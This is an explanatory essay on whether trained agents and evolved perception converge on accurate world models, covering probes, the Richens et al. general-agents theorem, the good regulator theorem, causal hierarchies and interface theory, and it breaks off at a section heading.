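# Do optimisation and learning systems converge on accurate world models, and what do those models omit?

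## What is a world model, and what would make one accurate?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is information inside a system that can be used to predict the states of its environment, or how those states change. Before the field existed, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the human mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Researchers now look for something similar in neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on large collections of adjustable numbers.

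A common claim is that training a system to perform well pushes it towards an ever more accurate world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a strong version of this for certain idealised agents, which need increasingly accurate models as they get better at a wide range of goals. How far the claim holds in general depends on what "world model" and "accurate" mean, and researchers use both terms loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, a world model predicts the results of actions, while in computer vision the term often means a video generator. Progress on one kind of model may not be comparable with progress on the other.

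### A robot on a line

For example, suppose a robot moves along a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5. It starts at position 1, and at each step it moves left, stays or moves right. Each end has a wall that stops the robot and a lamp that lights up whenever the robot stands there.

The state of an environment is the set of facts at one moment that are enough to predict what can happen next. In this example, the state is the robot's position. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. For instance, moving right from position 3 leads to position 4 with probability 1.

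The robot now chooses at random among its available moves, while an engineer records the moves and the lamps. She then trains a network to predict the next move from the record so far. This is a form of next-token prediction, the task on which developers first train language models. Optimisation here means gradually adjusting the network's numbers to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the targets. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next move.

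In the long run, a network that ignores the lamps and learns only how common each move is gets an average loss of about 1.09 (with natural logarithms). The robot chooses its moves at random, so the average cannot fall below about 0.97. The network can reach that minimum using only the lamps. If one is lit, two moves are open and the network should give each a probability of one half; if neither is lit, it should give each of the three moves a third. This lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and also knowing the robot's position would not lower it further.

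A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a system encodes an input or a state. This task needs only three patterns, one for the left end, one for the right end, and one shared by positions 2, 3 and 4. Coarsening means treating different states as one because the task does not distinguish them, so how much a network can coarsen depends on the task. If the engineer had also asked which lamp each possible move would light, the three middle positions would need different answers, and the network could no longer merge them.

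### Three things that go by the name

Some researchers use "world model" to mean an encoding of the present state. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and sends commands to the motors. Under the paper's definition, the network contains a world model if a simple function can convert its internal activity into the robot's position on a floor plan. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple predictor trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity.

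The definition needs two conditions. First, the function that reads a quantity from the network must be simple, because a complicated enough function could compute the quantity itself. Second, an equally simple function must not be able to read the same quantity straight from the input, or the network has learned nothing worth calling a world model. Good performance doesn't show that a program has a world model. A program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and Li and colleagues see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

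Others use "world model" to mean a predictor of how states change. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation of the transition function in which every probability is correct to within some fixed error. Planning requires a model of this kind, because an encoding of the vacuum cleaner's position is not enough to predict where it will be after a left turn.

In the most demanding sense, a world model is a compact law that explains the changes. For the robot on the line of five positions, a table with thirteen entries, one for each permitted move from each position, predicts every change perfectly. A rule that adds one for right, subtracts one for left and stops at the walls makes the same predictions. If a sixth position is added, the rule works again once one number is changed, but the table has no entry for the new position.

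*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) introduces its work with an example from astronomy. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system predicted what observers on Earth saw, but it wrongly implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. Copernicus's simpler system also gave accurate predictions for viewpoints other than Earth. Neural networks, too, can predict well without an accurate world model. One predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law of gravitation.

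### Four tests of accuracy

The easiest thing to measure is how well a system predicts data like those it trained on. The lamp-reading network gets the best possible score on this measure. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a nearly perfect score can be weak evidence of an accurate world model. In the paper's variant of Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal as long as its column has room. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, names a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. The paper also proves that a predictor which separates legal from illegal moves correctly after every possible sequence has recovered the game's rules in full. A predictor that is correct only nearly always may not have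 recovered them, because two different boards can allow the same moves for a very long time before a difference shows.

Recovering the state is a stricter test, and the lamp reader fails it because its internal activity is the same at positions 2, 3 and 4. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give a general reason why recovery is difficult. Different sets of hidden variables can fit the same observations equally well, so a good fit cannot single out the true ones. Recovery therefore also depends on inductive bias, the kinds of pattern a learner tends to assume when its data leave several open. For any single task, a preference for simple functions does not favour recovering the hidden variables, because a direct solution is at least as simple. With enough suitable tasks that draw on the same variables, recovering them once and reusing them becomes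 the simpler solution. The result also depends on the design of the network.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, can look back over all earlier items at every step. Ordinary next-token training therefore does nothing to make it keep what Teoh and colleagues call a "belief state", a summary of the past that is as good for predicting the future as the whole past would be. If the lamps were missing, the transformer could count all the robot's moves again at each step instead of keeping track of the robot's position.

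Other questions are about interventions. Suppose somebody manually switches on the right-hand lamp while the robot stands at position 3. The lamp-reading network now assigns zero probability to a move to the right, because the lamp and the wall always went together in the records. This is wrong, since the lamp does not block the robot.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts such questions into three levels. Association concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts, for instance by doubling the price. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a past case if someone had acted differently.

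The robot also illustrates the step from intervention to counterfactual. Suppose its wheels slip on one move in ten, whether it goes left or right, and it has just slipped while trying to go right. If dust on the wheels causes every slip, it would also have slipped going left, but if each direction has its own unreliable gear, it probably would not have. Trials of both moves cannot distinguish these explanations, because the robot would slip one time in ten under either.

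Pearl holds that passive observation cannot answer questions about interventions, however large the data. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved a general form of this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They showed that for almost all causal systems, in a precise mathematical sense, data at one level of the hierarchy leave questions at higher levels undetermined. A system can get past this limit by acting and recording what follows, which is why they place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention. Partial knowledge of what causes what can also be enough to answer such questions from passive data. Text is a mixed case because it is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Pearl also judged that no learning machine could answer questions about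 interventions it had not met before, but he was describing the machines of 2018. The theorem is about data, so it does not become outdated in the same way as machines change.

The remaining test is success on new tasks. The lamp reader's representation would be no help to a controller that has to park the robot at position 3. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested networks on a similar example, with the same line of five positions but no lamps, so the networks had to work out the position from the moves. After training, every network's top prediction was legal 100 per cent of the time, though a program that always answers "stay" would do as well. They then trained each network further on small invented tasks that gave every position a label of 0 or 1 at random, and checked whether it gave the same label to two sequences of moves ending at the same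 position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and an older recurrent design, the LSTM, scored 0.78. Scores were high on shorter lines and fell as the number of positions grew. The networks were also more likely to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal at both, a coarsening like the lamp reader's.

A system can also earn high reward on its original task without an accurate world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful if it preserves the full state and if predicting forward inside the model gives the same result as letting the environment advance and then encoding it. They tested three systems that learn an explicit predictor on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, and concluded that none solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully.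 Two of the three, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps, because the rest of the system compensated for the poor predictor. When they removed TD-MPC2's other learned parts and planned with the predictor alone, the versions that worked from camera images did much worse on two of the three tasks. Probes can also mislead. In a simulation where they added noise only to the transitions, a probe still read the state perfectly.

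### Converging on what?

If two laboratories trained networks of different designs on the lamp task, and both networks learned the same three categories, the networks would have converged with each other and on what the task requires. They would not have converged on the truth about where the robot is, and their agreement would be poor evidence that they had.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object to the idea that large networks come to represent things alike because they all approximate one underlying reality. They argue that the evidence of similarity also fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They add a problem from the philosophy of mind. If a horse in bad light sets off the same internal activity as a dog, correlation alone cannot settle whether that activity stands for dogs or for dogs and badly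 lit horses. They advise looking at what the rest of the system does with the activity, which depends on the system's task.

A model can leave things out without being faulty. A model of the atmosphere, in Zhu's example, captures the aspects that matter for forecasting the weather. *Physical AI* (2026) offers a good standard, which is that an internal state should preserve answers and need not reproduce every observation. Dropping the robot's colour is harmless compression, while placing the robot at position 4 when it is at 3 is an error. Merging positions 2, 3 and 4 is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what people will later want from the model. Suppose a cat sleeps at position 3 and never changes which moves are open. The merged model makes no false predictions and has the lowest possible loss, but it lacks the one fact that the cat's owner cares about. An error can show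 up as a failed prediction, but this kind of omission may never show up in the loss, however long training continues.

### The case for storing no model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that the search for internal models was a mistake. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail there is to know. A system therefore needs to sense the world appropriately and often enough. He also doubted that any single description could serve all purposes. For example, the boxes and heights that a monkey needs to register to reach a bunch of bananas don't help it tell whether the bananas are rotten.

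He offered his robots as evidence. One of them, Allen, treated each sonar echo as a push that weakened with the square of the distance, added up the pushes and moved accordingly. It sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then moved away. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, followed moving objects without hitting them, and the program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

Brooks's view works for some tasks on the line of five positions but has trouble with others. A robot that has to reach the right-hand end can move right until the lamp comes on. To stop at position 3 with the same two lamps, it has to go to one end and count two steps, and the count is a small stored state. Brooks could add a sensor at position 3, but no sensor can detect what an action will do before the robot takes it, which matters a good deal when a mistake has serious consequences. He later softened his position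 in *New Approaches to Robotics*, reporting that work in this style had come to use representations, expectations and plans, though still without the central, symbolic representations of traditional AI.

Richens and colleagues grant that agents built without an explicit model largely support Brooks's view, since many of them now handle a wide range of tasks. But they argue that such agents may have learned a model anyway, and that if an agent is capable enough, one can work out the transition function from its choices of action alone.

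## Does doing well at many tasks require an accurate world model?

The idea that a capable agent must contain a model of its surroundings is older than modern machine learning. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They concluded that designing a good regulator requires making a model of the system it regulates, but they proved a much weaker claim than the one in the title. Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists still cite the theorem as proof that intelligent behaviour needs an internal model.

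### The good regulator theorem

A regulator responds to the state of some system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A thermostat, for example, responds to the weather by switching a heater on or off, and the outcome is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcome becomes more spread out. This standard ignores whether the outcome is desirable, so a thermostat that reliably heated the room to 60 degrees Celsius would count as good.

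The proof first shows that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Suppose that on cold days the thermostat sometimes switches the heater on and sometimes leaves it off, and that this leads to two different temperatures. If it always chose the response that leads to the more common temperature, the outcomes would be more concentrated and the entropy would fall. The regulator may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby rule this out as unnecessary complexity. The response is then a fixed function of the system's state, and this function is all they mean by a model.

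Conant and Ashby's definition of a model can be met by a function that gives the same response to every state. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, gives the example of a golfer on a green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every putt goes in. Always holding the putter at 63 degrees is perfect regulation with no unnecessary complexity, so it counts as a model of where the hole is, even though the putter's angle carries no information about the hole.

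### Attempts at repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, looked for conditions that would force a regulator to build something that deserves to be called a model. In this version, information arrives in two batches, and the regulator keeps only a summary of the first. The second batch determines which problem the regulator has to solve, and the regulator must act using only the summary and the second batch. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally and stores as little as possible. Wentworth also assumes that the problems are varied enough that, for any two different beliefs about the system, at least one possible problem has different best actions under the two beliefs.

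Under these conditions, the summary must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first batch. If the summary merged inputs that imply different probabilities, the regulator would sometimes act wrongly, and if it separated inputs that imply the same probabilities, it would waste storage. For example, suppose the robot on the line of five positions knows where it started, receives a record of its moves, and then has to go to whichever position somebody names. It must store its present position and nothing else from the record. If the destination is always the right-hand end, it can ignore the record and move right four times.

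The need for an accurate world model comes mainly from the variety of later problems. The limit on storage also matters, but it is weaker for a transformer, which can look back over its whole input.

Control engineers have their own version of the theorem, the internal model principle, which dates from the 1970s. In its classical form, a controller that keeps a machine on target despite disturbances that follow a pattern, such as waves rocking a ship, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, describes this result as precise for linear systems whose rules stay the same over time. Extending it to nonlinear systems requires further assumptions about their structure, and no complete equivalent is generally available.

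Thobani thinks that the principle, too, relies on a definition of "model" that is far too broad. In the version he examines, a controller contains a model if each of its states determines the next and each state of the outside process corresponds to a different state of the controller. A bicycle's suspension spring can meet both conditions, because each ground height compresses it to a different length. Yet nobody could use the spring to predict the ground ahead, since it carries information only while the ground is pushing on it.

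One could tighten the definition by requiring that the outside process no longer affects the controller. Thobani's counterexample is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, and no later wave moves it. Radioactive decay inside the rock serves as a clock. Each later wave's height is a function of the rock's location and the clock reading, so the rock still meets the definition. But an observer would already have to know the waves' pattern to work out their heights from the rock. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

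Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that models can be trivial and treat them as something an observer attributes to a system. They start from a set of good situations, where a situation pairs a state of the agent with a state of its environment. An agent is a good regulator if there is some group of good situations that it never leaves once inside. The observer then interprets each of the agent's internal states in the group as a "belief" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state there. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently as the agent acts and senses, at least in deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

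Suppose the robot on the line, with its two lamps, has the task of never pushing against a wall. It has two internal settings. In the first, it moves right until the right-hand lamp lights, then switches to the second, in which it moves left until the left-hand lamp lights. The first setting occurs only at positions 1 to 4, and the second only at positions 2 to 5. An observer can interpret each setting as a belief that the robot is somewhere in the corresponding range, and the change of setting as an update. These beliefs are true and sufficient for the task, though they give little information about where the robot is.

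Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers every good regulator, but it sets no minimum for how informative the regulator's model has to be. Even a doorstop counts as a good regulator. It has only one internal state, so its "belief" that the door is somewhere acceptable never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, updating their beliefs as they eliminate suspects one by one. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designing a regulator always means building a model first.

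Ruffini avoids relying on an observer by measuring how much information the regulator shares with the world. He compares the length of the shortest program that could produce the world's output with the regulator on and with it off. If the regulator shortens this program by Δ bits, explanations of the output in which the regulator and world share little information become improbable. The upper limit on such an explanation's probability halves for each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ. The result concerns only which explanations are likely, and the shared information need not include a copy of the world's dynamics.

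### How choices reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues, like Wentworth, get their result by assuming that the agent can handle many different tasks. Their agent follows a policy, a rule that determines the next action from the goal and everything that has happened so far. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees the full state.

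A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching position 3 at some point and position 4 one step later. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal may also offer a choice between several sequences. The failure rate, δ, is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth n, an agent with δ = 0.2 succeeds with at least 80 per cent of the highest probability that any agent could reach, so goals that no agent can achieve do not count against it.

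Suppose the robot's wheels slip on one move in ten, and an engineer wants to discover this from the robot's choices. She gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- Move left first, then try fifty times to move right from position 3, with at most k successes.
- Stay still first, then make the same fifty attempts, with more than k successes.

The robot cannot influence how many attempts succeed, so it should commit to the more likely alternative. If k is 10, it should stay still, because it will almost certainly succeed more than ten times. If k is 49, it should move left. The engineer asks the question for every k from 0 upwards and notes the value at which the robot's first move changes, so she doesn't need to watch the fifty attempts.

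A perfect robot changes its first move at k = 45, which is the median number of successes. The procedure subtracts a half from 45 and divides by 50, which gives an estimate of 0.89 for a true probability of 0.9. A less reliable robot may change too early or too late, because a wrong choice only slightly lowers its chance of success when the two alternatives are almost equally likely. The engineer can reconstruct the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

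Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the opening move adds one, so fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101. If P is the true probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For n = 101, δ = 0 and P = 0.5, the error bound is about 0.07. The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals, so depth can make up for unreliability. An agent that achieves goals only a tenth as often as an optimal agent (δ = 0.9) has the same error bound at a depth of 1,001 as the optimal agent has at 101.

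### Rare events and immediate goals

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With the same perfect agent and P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. An event with a probability of 1 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance of never happening in fifty attempts, so the best bet on each of the engineer's questions is "at most k", just as it would be for an impossible event. An agent can therefore answer all the questions perfectly while treating the event as impossible. The engineer would need goals with a depth of almost 20,000 to bring the bound down to a tenth of the event's probability.

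In principle, the engineer could ask better questions. If the environment contained a fair coin, she could ask the agent to choose between the rare event on the next attempt and seven heads in a row, which has a probability of about 0.008. She could then offer six heads in a row, at about 0.016. If the agent chose the event the first time and the heads the second, its choices would show that the event's probability lies between the two. But whichever it chose, the agent would fail about 99 times in 100. The definition of a competent agent covers such goals because it compares the agent only with the best possible performance, but training that rewards success would give a system little practice at them.

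Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may need to model only common transitions. If the agent is a robot that works near people, its model could leave out an accident that happens once in a thousand trips.

They also prove that an agent with only immediate goals needs no model of this kind. If every goal has to be achieved in the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is best for each set of target states. For instance, a robot at position 3 that has to be at position 4 next should move right, whether its wheels slip one time in ten or six times in ten. In general, any set of best choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and a given transition there can have any probability from 0 to 1. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore cannot put any limit on that probability.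 Longer goals change this because the agent has to weigh several chances against each other.

### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps.

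| Steps of experience | Mean error, depth setting 10 | Mean error, depth setting 100 | Mean error, depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped at first, but beyond a setting of about 100 they made almost no difference, and the remaining error depended on how much the agent had experienced. This error is about the size that limited experience would produce. Ten thousand steps allow about 100 trials for each pair of state and action, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

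Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption of a failure rate below 1 on every goal. The procedure still worked, since the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for the method, but the experiment can't show that training without an explicit model produces one, because the researchers built the agents to learn a model and plan with it, then hid that model from the procedure.

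### New goals and new environments

A transition function can leave causal questions open. Suppose the right-hand end of the line has a buzzer as well as a lamp, and the two always come on together. Either one may trigger the other. A robot that has to reach the end, or set off both signals, doesn't need to know which triggers which. But it would need to know that to predict whether the buzzer will still sound after somebody unscrews the lamp.

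In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that face distribution shifts, which are differences between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it operates. Researchers already knew that an accurate causal model lets an agent find good policies after a shift. Richens and Everitt proved the converse, that an agent whose regret (how far its performance falls short of the best possible) stays low across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

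The later theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns new goals in a fixed environment, and they point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge. An agent can be optimal for every goal in its usual surroundings without knowing whether the lamp triggers the buzzer. So success at many tasks isn't evidence that the agent will cope when somebody changes how the environment works.

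### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose at random among several actions, and they rarely see the full state of the world. Two papers from 2026 extend the theorem to such agents. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that an agent that randomises still needs a model as long as its failure rate is below one half. Otherwise, it could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, and its answers would reveal nothing. The guarantee is looser than in the original theorem. For fifty attempts, P = 0.5 and no failures, the bound rises from about 0.07 to 0.11.

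Cifuentes then proves that the same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even none of it. A blind agent can hardly tell where it is, but it can still achieve the goals because they refer to the true states, whether or not the agent sees them, and have no deadline. After its first move, the agent can wander at random until it has made all the attempts, and it may achieve the goal without ever noticing. It only has to get the opening bet right, and for that it needs the probability.

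Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is odd. If the goals referred to observations instead, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. A further result shows that the agent needs to master only goals with two alternative sequences, whereas the original questions combine a huge number of sequences.

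*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with one of low average regret over a set of tests. Each test is a bet, and a wrong bet loses more when the answer is clearer. If an event has a probability of 0.9, always betting against it loses 89 per cent of the achievable success. At a probability of 0.55, the loss is only 18 per cent. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about clear cases, but limits errors less in cases that are nearly even.

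For agents that see only part of the state, Nayebi uses bets about observations, such as whether the right-hand lamp will light up after one move to the right. A fair bet shows only whether the agent should consider the event more likely than not, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same choice. Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries, with chances evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95, a perfect agent's choices reveal the probabilities with a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 0.05.

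Such bets can also require an agent to remember. Neither lamp is lit at positions 2 and 4, so the robot's latest observation is the same at both, but one move to the right lights a lamp only from position 4. To do well on this bet, the robot must remember enough of its past moves to tell the two positions apart. If all the bets concern a single move to the right, it can still treat positions 2 and 3 as one. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep distinctions its tasks never test. If two agents keep only the distinctions that the same tests require, their memories must match apart from labelling.

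### Why counterfactuals stay out of reach

Even a perfect transition function doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The robot with slipping wheels has the same transition function whether dust causes the slipping or each direction has its own gear and the gears fail independently. But the probability that both moves would have failed at a given moment is 0.1 with dust and 0.01 with separate gears.

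The robot can make only one move at a time, so the difference never affects whether it achieves a goal, and deeper goals and better performance don't help. Nayebi proves this in general, even for an agent that is optimal on all the tests. The exception is a deterministic environment, where the transition function determines exactly what each action would have led to. In other environments, answering counterfactual questions also requires knowing the hidden sources of chance and how they affect different actions.

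A planner can work without this knowledge because planning requires only predictions of what each available action is likely to do. An accident investigator needs it because the main question is often whether a different action would have prevented the accident.

### Does the agent have the model, and does it use it?

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or knows anything in a deeper sense. A policy can encode an accurate model even if the agent never plans. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. If the agent can be asked 51 questions about each, a designer could store every correct opening move in a table of 102,000 entries, and the moves for getting from any state to any other in a second table of 400. An agent that only looked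 up its moves in these tables would answer every question perfectly without predicting anything, and the engineer could still extract an accurate transition function from its choices.

This is only partly the same problem as Thobani's rock. An observer has to know the waves already to read them off the rock, whereas the engineer needs only the agent's choices. The same procedure recovers the true probabilities for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, while older theorems in decision theory can assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random. So the table does contain the information, but it doesn't meet Thobani's other requirement, that the agent itself uses the predictions.

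A very general agent plausibly has to compute its answers from something compact, because no table could cover the vast number of possible goals. But this argument is about storage and generalisation, and it goes beyond the theorem, whose proof needs only a small set of questions. Researchers have to look inside an agent, for example with probes, to find out whether it uses a model. They may also learn more this way than from the agent's choices, because an agent with a good model can still plan badly.

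The choice of questions also matters. Asking whether an event will happen more than k times in fifty attempts is almost asking for its probability, so good answers unsurprisingly reveal that probability. Everyday tasks test this knowledge less directly. A robot that loads a dishwasher never has to say whether a plate will slip more than three times in fifty, and it may do well by gripping every plate firmly. The theorem could still apply if the robot's tasks required the same distinctions, but someone would have to show that they do.

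### How well do the assumptions fit real systems?

The assumption of uniform competence is the hardest to defend. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) holds that general agents cannot perform equally well on all tasks, and proposes certifying their models one transition at a time. The method uses the agent's failure rate on goals that isolate a transition to bound the model's error on that transition alone. An agent might then have a certified model of how doors open but not of how glass breaks. This seems to describe current systems better than a single level of accuracy for the whole world, and it fits Nayebi's conclusion that an agent's tasks determine what it has to represent.

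The theorem also assumes that the agent can always return to an earlier state. The proof needs this because the agent must make each of its fifty attempts from the same state. A robot can repeat a move along a line in this way, but not an irreversible action such as breaking a particular glass. Many of the events that matter most in practice are rare and irreversible, so the theorem gives little assurance about them.

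The real world is also open-ended, and its rules change. Richens and colleagues conclude that if an agent needs an accurate model to be reliable at long tasks, then no agent can be reliable at them where such a model can't be learned. It would have to keep learning as it acted, and only as fast as the world responds. A system that performs well in a complicated setting may have learned an accurate model, but its tasks may also have been so short, narrow or tolerant of error that it didn't need one. For instance, a model trained only to estimate the value of actions can ignore anything that doesn't change those values.

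## When does optimisation favour leaving things out?

A system can ignore any fact that never affects how well it does. Some researchers go further and argue that optimisation favours systems that represent the world wrongly. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes the best-known version of this argument, which is about evolution. Evolution is a kind of optimisation because it favours the traits that leave the most offspring.

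*The interface theory of perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015) compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and square, but the file itself has no colour or shape. The icon is useful because it lets people open the file without thinking about the electronics. The paper argues that animals similarly perceive what they need in order to act, and that even the space and time they perceive may be nothing like reality.

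### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), support this view with a theorem. An animal has to choose between several sites, and each site gives it a sensory signal. The animal knows how likely each state of the world is, given a signal, and what each state would pay. Prakash and colleagues compare two ways of choosing:

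- "Truth" finds the most probable state behind each signal, then picks the signal whose most probable state pays the most.
- "Fitness-only" finds the average payoff for each signal, over all the states that could lie behind it, and picks the signal with the highest average.

In their numerical example there are three foods and two signals. Suppose the signals are a sweet smell and a sour smell.

| Food | Payoff | Share of sweet-smelling items | Share of sour-smelling items |
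|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The Truth strategy classifies the sweet item as B and the sour item as C, so it always chooses sweet and earns 5 on average. The Fitness-only strategy chooses sour and averages 6.6, because one sour item in five is the very nutritious food A.

Prakash and colleagues' theorem is a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but not against accurate models. They conclude that estimating the true state of the world brings no evolutionary benefit, but Fitness-only needs every number in the table, including the true probabilities of the foods. Truth discards all the probabilities once it has found the largest in each column. An animal with a perfectly accurate model of which foods smell sweet or sour would do best to choose exactly as Fitness-only does.

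They also estimate that Fitness-only beats Truth in at least a fraction (n − 3)/(n − 1) of all possible combinations of payoffs and probabilities, where n is the number of percepts, or signals, that the animal's senses can produce. For eleven percepts, this is 80 per cent. The proof treats the two strategies' choices of signal as unrelated, but in nature similar states often have similar payoffs. If each percept covers a narrow range of states, the payoff of the most probable state is then close to the average for that percept, and the two strategies will rarely differ by much.

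Prakash and colleagues argue that even if payoffs change over time, the theorem still holds at each moment, because both strategies face the same payoffs. This assumes that the animal can recalculate its averages. Suppose food A goes bad and its payoff falls from 20 to 2. The averages become 3.6 for sweet and 3 for sour, so the animal should switch to sweet. It can work this out if it has kept the probabilities in the table, but not if it has kept only the old averages.

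### A creature with two percepts

The theorem takes the animal's percepts as given. Interface theory is also about which percepts evolve, and the case that optimisation favours leaving things out is stronger for that question.

Suppose a creature has to choose between two waterholes. The depth of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 centimetres, and the two depths are independent. Shallow water is muddy and deep water hides crocodiles, so the payoff for a depth of x centimetres is 1 − |x − 50|/50, which is 1 at 50 centimetres and 0 at either extreme. The creature has only two percepts, so it has to sort all depths into two groups. If both waterholes look the same, it chooses at random.

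Splitting shallow from deep at 50 centimetres preserves the order of the depths, but both groups have an average payoff of 0.5, so the creature might as well choose blindly. Splitting middling depths (25 to 75) from extreme ones gives groups with averages of 0.75 and 0.25. At least one waterhole is middling three times out of four, so the creature earns

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

A creature that saw exact depths would average about 0.667, so this one distinction captures three quarters of the possible gain. A single cut between shallower and deeper water would average at most 0.5625, with the cut at 25 or 75 centimetres. Evolution would therefore favour a creature that cannot tell a nearly empty waterhole from a nearly full one.

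Now suppose the creature also hides from predators in the water, and its payoff for hiding is x/100, so deeper is always better. A creature that sees only "middling" and "extreme" hides no better than chance, because the extreme group contains both the best and the worst hiding places. A creature that splits depths at 50 centimetres earns 0.625 for hiding but only 0.5 for drinking. If the creature drinks and hides equally often, it averages 0.5625 with either split.

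A single cut at about 33 centimetres scores higher than both of them, with 0.556 for drinking and 0.611 for hiding, an average of 0.583. No other way of sorting the depths into two groups does as well, except the mirror-image cut at 67 centimetres, so the best division now preserves order.

The reason is easier to see in a creature with four percepts. It can tell middling depths from extreme ones, which is the best distinction for drinking, and shallow from deep, which is the best distinction for hiding. Together, these distinctions separate the depths into 0–25, 25–50, 50–75 and 75–100 centimetres, giving the creature a rough measure of depth.

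This argument assumes that the creature's perception stays the same when its goal changes. If the creature saw "middling" and "extreme" when thirsty, but "shallow" and "deep" when in danger, it would earn 0.625 on each task with only two percepts at a time.

### Do varied goals favour the truth?

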